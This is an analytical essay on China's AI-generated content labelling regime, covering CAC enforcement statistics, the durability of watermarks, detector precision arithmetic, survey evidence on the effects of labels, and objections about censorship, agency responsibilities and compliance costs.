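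A negative result from any of these methods is weak evidence that content was not AI-generated. The maker may not have added a mark, someone may have removed it, or the detector may have missed the signs of AI generation.

Even a correct result shows only where the content came from. A reporter might have made the flood video as an honest illustration of a real flood that nobody had filmed, and it would still get the "confirmed" notice. Genuine footage of a flood in another city three years ago, posted as today's news, should pass all of these checks without an AI notice, because no AI made it.

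## Are technical tools enough?

Technical tools could control harmful AI content by themselves only if four premises held:

1. The duties reach the tools that people use to make such content.
2. Marks survive copying and editing.
3. Detection catches content that arrives without a mark.
4. Labels change what viewers believe, or help officials trace the source.

Good detection could partly make up for tools that escape the rules and for marks that are lost. But even an accurate label achieves little if viewers ignore it and no official acts on it.

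### Do the duties reach the right tools?

The CAC has enforced the duties. Between April and June 2025, before the labelling Measures took effect, it dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). In November it acted against apps that failed to label their output, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025). In February 2026 it took a larger action against unlabelled content. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major action the regulator had disclosed since labelling became compulsory.

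The CAC has also enforced the rules against large companies. In April 2026 it ordered three ByteDance products, the apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, to comply with the labelling rules. It also penalised the people responsible but gave no details, Reuters noted. Days later it announced a four-month campaign against AI misuse, which also covered model registration and safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

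The table combines figures from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026), 证券时报's *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置*, and CAC notices from September and November 2026.

| Announced | Main targets | Accounts | Items | AI products, sites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI content without labels | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | Not given |
| July 2026 | Campaign, first phase: unregistered models, weak filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million | Over 14,000 |
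| September 2026 | Campaign, second phase: false or violent content, impersonation, harm to minors | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million | Over 2,400 |
| November 2026 | Impersonation of public figures | 3,961 | Over 47,000 | Not given |

These counts cover only what officials and platforms caught, so they can't show how much escaped. Only the February action was mainly about labels, and even that count includes fabricated stories and impersonation. People in China made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), or about 5.5 million a day. At that rate, 543,000 items is less than two and a half hours' output, though the comparison is rough because many clips carry labels or never appear online. Independent researchers could learn more by uploading files of known origin to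 each platform and counting how many received the right notice.

The people with the most to hide can also avoid registered services. Xin and Wang (2026), in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, point to third-party apps, plug-ins and models that people run on their own machines. They also warn that smaller companies, under pressure to make money and win customers, may bypass safety protections. The campaign figures suggest that there are many unregistered services. Officials dealt with over 14,000 products in the first phase alone, while the CAC's lists of filed services and registered applications had 2,200 entries at the end of October, although the categories don't match exactly.

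Much abuse, though, comes from amateurs using whatever tools are easiest to find. *智能时代公共安全体系面临的技术挑战* (Cao, Sheng and Li, 2025) describes the fake sexual images that spread through South Korean chat groups in 2024, with victims at more than 500 schools. Ordinary people, many of them minors, made the images with publicly available tools. Provider duties could have prevented some of this if they had applied to those tools. App stores can extend the duties to smaller developers, and Huawei has added a dedicated check of filings and labels to its store, according to 证券时报. These measures would still not stop the swindler with a private voice-cloning tool.

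### Do marks survive?

An implicit label apparently survived long enough to help investigators in at least one cross-border case, discussed below, but one case can't show how often labels survive. To measure that, a company would have to mark a large set of files, put them through ordinary uploading, compression and cropping, and report how many marks its software could still read. It would also have to report how often the software found marks in unmarked files. Since watermarks are optional, a company can comply with the rules without testing them this way.

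Harmful content can also survive without the file that carried the mark, as with the screen recording of the flood video. Xin and Wang describe the sexualised images that users made with Grok, the chatbot linked to the social network X. Even if X removes them, it can't fully deal with copies that users have moved to other platforms, edited again or combined with other material.

Cao and colleagues propose a watermark that stays with the content and contains the model's version and the user's identity number. This would help the police more than the current metadata, which does not identify the user. It would also create a serious privacy risk, because anyone who could read the watermark and match the number to a person could identify the maker of a harmless joke or political satire.

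*基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究* (Sheng, Liu and Yao, 2026) favors requiring a result and letting companies choose between watermarks, metadata and blockchain records. This is easier for companies, but platforms would then need to read many different marks. *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, by the computer scientist Lyu (2026), puts more weight on secure provenance, including cryptographic signatures on media. If a newspaper signs its real photographs, readers can check the signature, and a forger gains nothing by removing it. But most people's photographs are unsigned, so a missing signature proves very little.

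### Can detection fill the gaps?

People need help recognizing AI-generated content. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which 4,600 participants could not reliably tell AI text from human text using their own rules of thumb. Lyu writes that a few seconds of audio are now enough to clone a voice convincingly, and that newer video models no longer produce the flicker and warping that used to reveal fakes.

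Detection software has had some success. According to Cao and colleagues, it has helped police solve several cases of AI forgery, and banks routinely use it to verify transactions. During the second phase of the 2026 campaign, platforms including Douyin, Weibo and Bilibili expanded their libraries of faces, voiceprints and prohibited samples, according to the CAC's September notice. Such libraries are most useful for protecting people already in them, such as celebrities, and may do little when a swindler clones the voice of a victim's friend or relative.

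New generators are the main problem for detection. Detectors learn from the output of existing models, and Cao and colleagues warn that they may become less accurate or fail altogether when a new model appears. Criminals also rework their material to hide its origin. The Chinese review *深度伪造内容检测的挑战及可行技术路径* lists four central weaknesses: poor robustness in complex settings, poor performance on new kinds of forgery, a shortage of shared data and benchmarks, and a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The shortage of benchmarks matters because a company's claim of 95% accuracy means little if the company chose the test files.

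Romero-Moreno's *Deepfake detection in generative AI* distinguishes recall, the share of fakes a detector finds, from precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A detector can have high recall even if about half of its flags are wrong.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 50,000 (5%) are unlabelled AI content and the other 950,000 contain nothing made by AI. A detector catches 90% of the AI content and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It misses 5,000 AI uploads, correctly flags 45,000 and wrongly flags 47,500 others, so only about 49% of its flags are correct.

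Let *p* be the share of uploads that are unlabelled AI content, *s* the share of these that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other uploads that it wrongly flags. Precision is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the table, *s* stays at 90% while *p* and *f* vary.

| Unlabelled AI content (*p*) | Wrongly flagged (*f*) | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
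| 5% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 20% | 5% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 82% |
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

The last row implies that if more people label their AI content, a larger share of the detector's flags will be wrong, because less unlabelled AI content remains to be found. A detector that is good enough for a platform with a lot of unlabelled AI content may therefore be unacceptable on one where nearly everyone follows the labelling rules.

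Most AI content is also harmless. If one in 50 of the unlabelled AI files in the first example were a fraud or a malicious fake, only about 1% of the detector's flags (900 of 92,500) would be for harmful files. Cao and colleagues argue that films and customer-service bots use the same techniques as criminals, so detectors flag them too, which hinders legitimate work and burdens regulators.

One answer is to attach only mild consequences to a flag, as the Measures do with their "suspected" notice. Another is human review, but reviewing 92,500 flags at a minute each would take more than 1,500 hours. To improve detection, Cao and colleagues propose a large general model that can learn to detect new kinds of forgery from a few examples, tests and drills under realistic conditions, and simple phone tools that warn people during video calls. They describe their aim as using technology to solve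 technical problems, which is very close to the slogan. Their proposals would probably raise *s* and lower *f*, though forgers would keep adapting.

### Do labels change anything?

The most direct Chinese figures appear in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (October 2026), which cites media reports on the work of an AI governance team at a university in western China. The team's sample survey, carried out in the last quarter of 2025 after the Measures took effect, found that users' questioning of content from unknown sources had risen by nearly 40%. The team also helped trace a piece of AI-generated fake news across borders. Implicit labels made it possible to quickly identify the generation tool and the points through which the story spread, and the time needed to hold someone responsible fell from an average of 72 hours to 12.

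The article doesn't name the university or give the sample size, the method of choosing respondents, the wording of the questions or the earlier figure used for the comparison. "Nearly 40%" is also ambiguous. If half of users had questioned such content before, a 40% increase would bring the share to 70%, while an increase of 40 percentage points would bring it to 90%.

Labels may not have caused the change either, because people were also hearing more about deepfakes. Researchers can separate the two effects by randomly choosing who sees a label. Li and Yang used this design in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility*, and looked separately at whether people thought a message accurate, found it credible and intended to share it. Separate measures are useful because a viewer may doubt a video and share it anyway. More questioning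 isn't always an improvement, because someone who doubts everything of unknown origin will also doubt a genuine flood video.

The tracing result is encouraging but weak, because it compares an average with a single case that may have been unusually easy. Still, labels could plausibly help with tracing. Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Procuratorate Daily that labels turn an abstract question of legal fault into digital marks that investigators can verify and trace. Investigators may need only one copy with its label intact to find the service that generated the content, whereas a warning helps only the people who see a copy that still has it.

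The same article concedes that much AI content in short videos, illustrated posts and livestreams still has no label. Some viewers may get no warning, and if people come to expect a label on anything made by AI, they may trust an unlabelled fake more than they did before. The present evidence seems to support labels more as an aid to tracing than as a warning.

### Objections that better tools would not answer

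Some critics would object to relying on technical tools even if every mark survived and every detector were accurate. Cai (2025), in *Cyberspace Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI lacks the capacity for normative reasoning, so humans must set the values, make the rules and take final responsibility. Hu, Wu and Wang (2025), in *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究*, warn that a system designed for efficiency can crowd out fairness, and that people disagree about what fairness requires.

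The CAC's September notice for the 2026 campaign, for example, lists accounts that used AI to rework *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, radically changing the characters and inventing lurid plots to attract viewers. A detector might show that AI made these videos, but it can't settle whether a crude parody of a classic deserves punishment, which reasonable people will disagree about.

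The censorship objection is harder to answer. Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market*, report that many scholars of politics and international relations see China's digital governance as "digital authoritarianism", designed mainly to strengthen the regime. Chen and Xu consider this view one-sided. They argue that commercial interests and social concerns, such as protecting children, also shape the rules, and that companies help create them.

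Chen and Xu are probably right that the motives are mixed, but the objection still holds. A filter that blocks scams can also block political criticism, whatever its designers intended. Chen and Xu observe that tools from less sensitive areas, such as gaming addiction, later spread to more contested ones, such as algorithmic surveillance. The idea of harm is also broad enough that content can count as a violation without deceiving anyone. In August 2025, according to Procuratorate Daily, prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model would generate pictures of soldiers smoking, with tattoos or in revealing clothes, which the newspaper describes as seriously damaging the image of soldiers.

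Sheng and colleagues, who work at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, object to how responsibility is divided among agencies. A false story made with AI may fall under both the CAC and the police, and a company's use of data under both the CAC and the industry ministry. The agencies can then duplicate work or leave it to one another, and they do not routinely share information. Sheng and colleagues propose clearer boundaries, a shared risk platform and a coordinating office led by the CAC rather than their own ministry.

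It is also unclear how responsibility is divided among the companies and people involved. Sheng and colleagues say the rules do not settle the legal role of a user who steers a model with prompts. Xin and Wang give the example of Alien Chat, China's first criminal case to end in convictions of AI service providers over pornographic content. A main dispute was whether the defendants' changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, had directly caused the sexual conversations. A perfect label on each conversation would have identified the service but would not have resolved that dispute.

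Technical tools also cost small companies far more per user, because keyword lists and test banks take much the same work whether a company has a thousand users or a hundred million. Sheng and colleagues call the cost of tracing a reasonable part of a company's social responsibility, but they suggest subsidies and tax relief so that companies do not bear all the costs of content safety. Xin and Wang want regulators to support and guide smaller companies as well as police them. Without such help, the rules may favour large companies and lead some small ones not to comply.

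The official reply to these objections is that technology works alongside law, as in Li Qiangzhi's double line of defence. Xiong Xiaobiao, a law scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, gives a fuller version in Procuratorate Daily, arguing that legal and technical norms should merge so that tools such as metadata labels turn abstract duties into mechanisms a machine can carry out. This answers the point about values well, because people make the law and the tool only applies it. It is a much weaker answer to the censorship objection, because the law itself contains the political prohibitions that the filters enforce.

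Another reply is that coverage will widen in stages. The growth of the duties between 2022 and the upload tags of May 2026 gives this some support. By July 2026 the CAC had confirmed that short-video platforms had acted on failures to follow the tagging policy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* (2026). Writing in *Procuratorate Daily*, Wu Xuan of Shanghai Normal University describes Chinese AI legislation as moving in small, quick steps, with separate rules for particular problems.

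Gradual expansion can cover more apps and give companies time to adapt. But each new duty adds to costs that small companies already struggle with, and separate rules can leave the agencies' roles overlapping. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on a comprehensive AI law, which could at least settle which agency is responsible for what.
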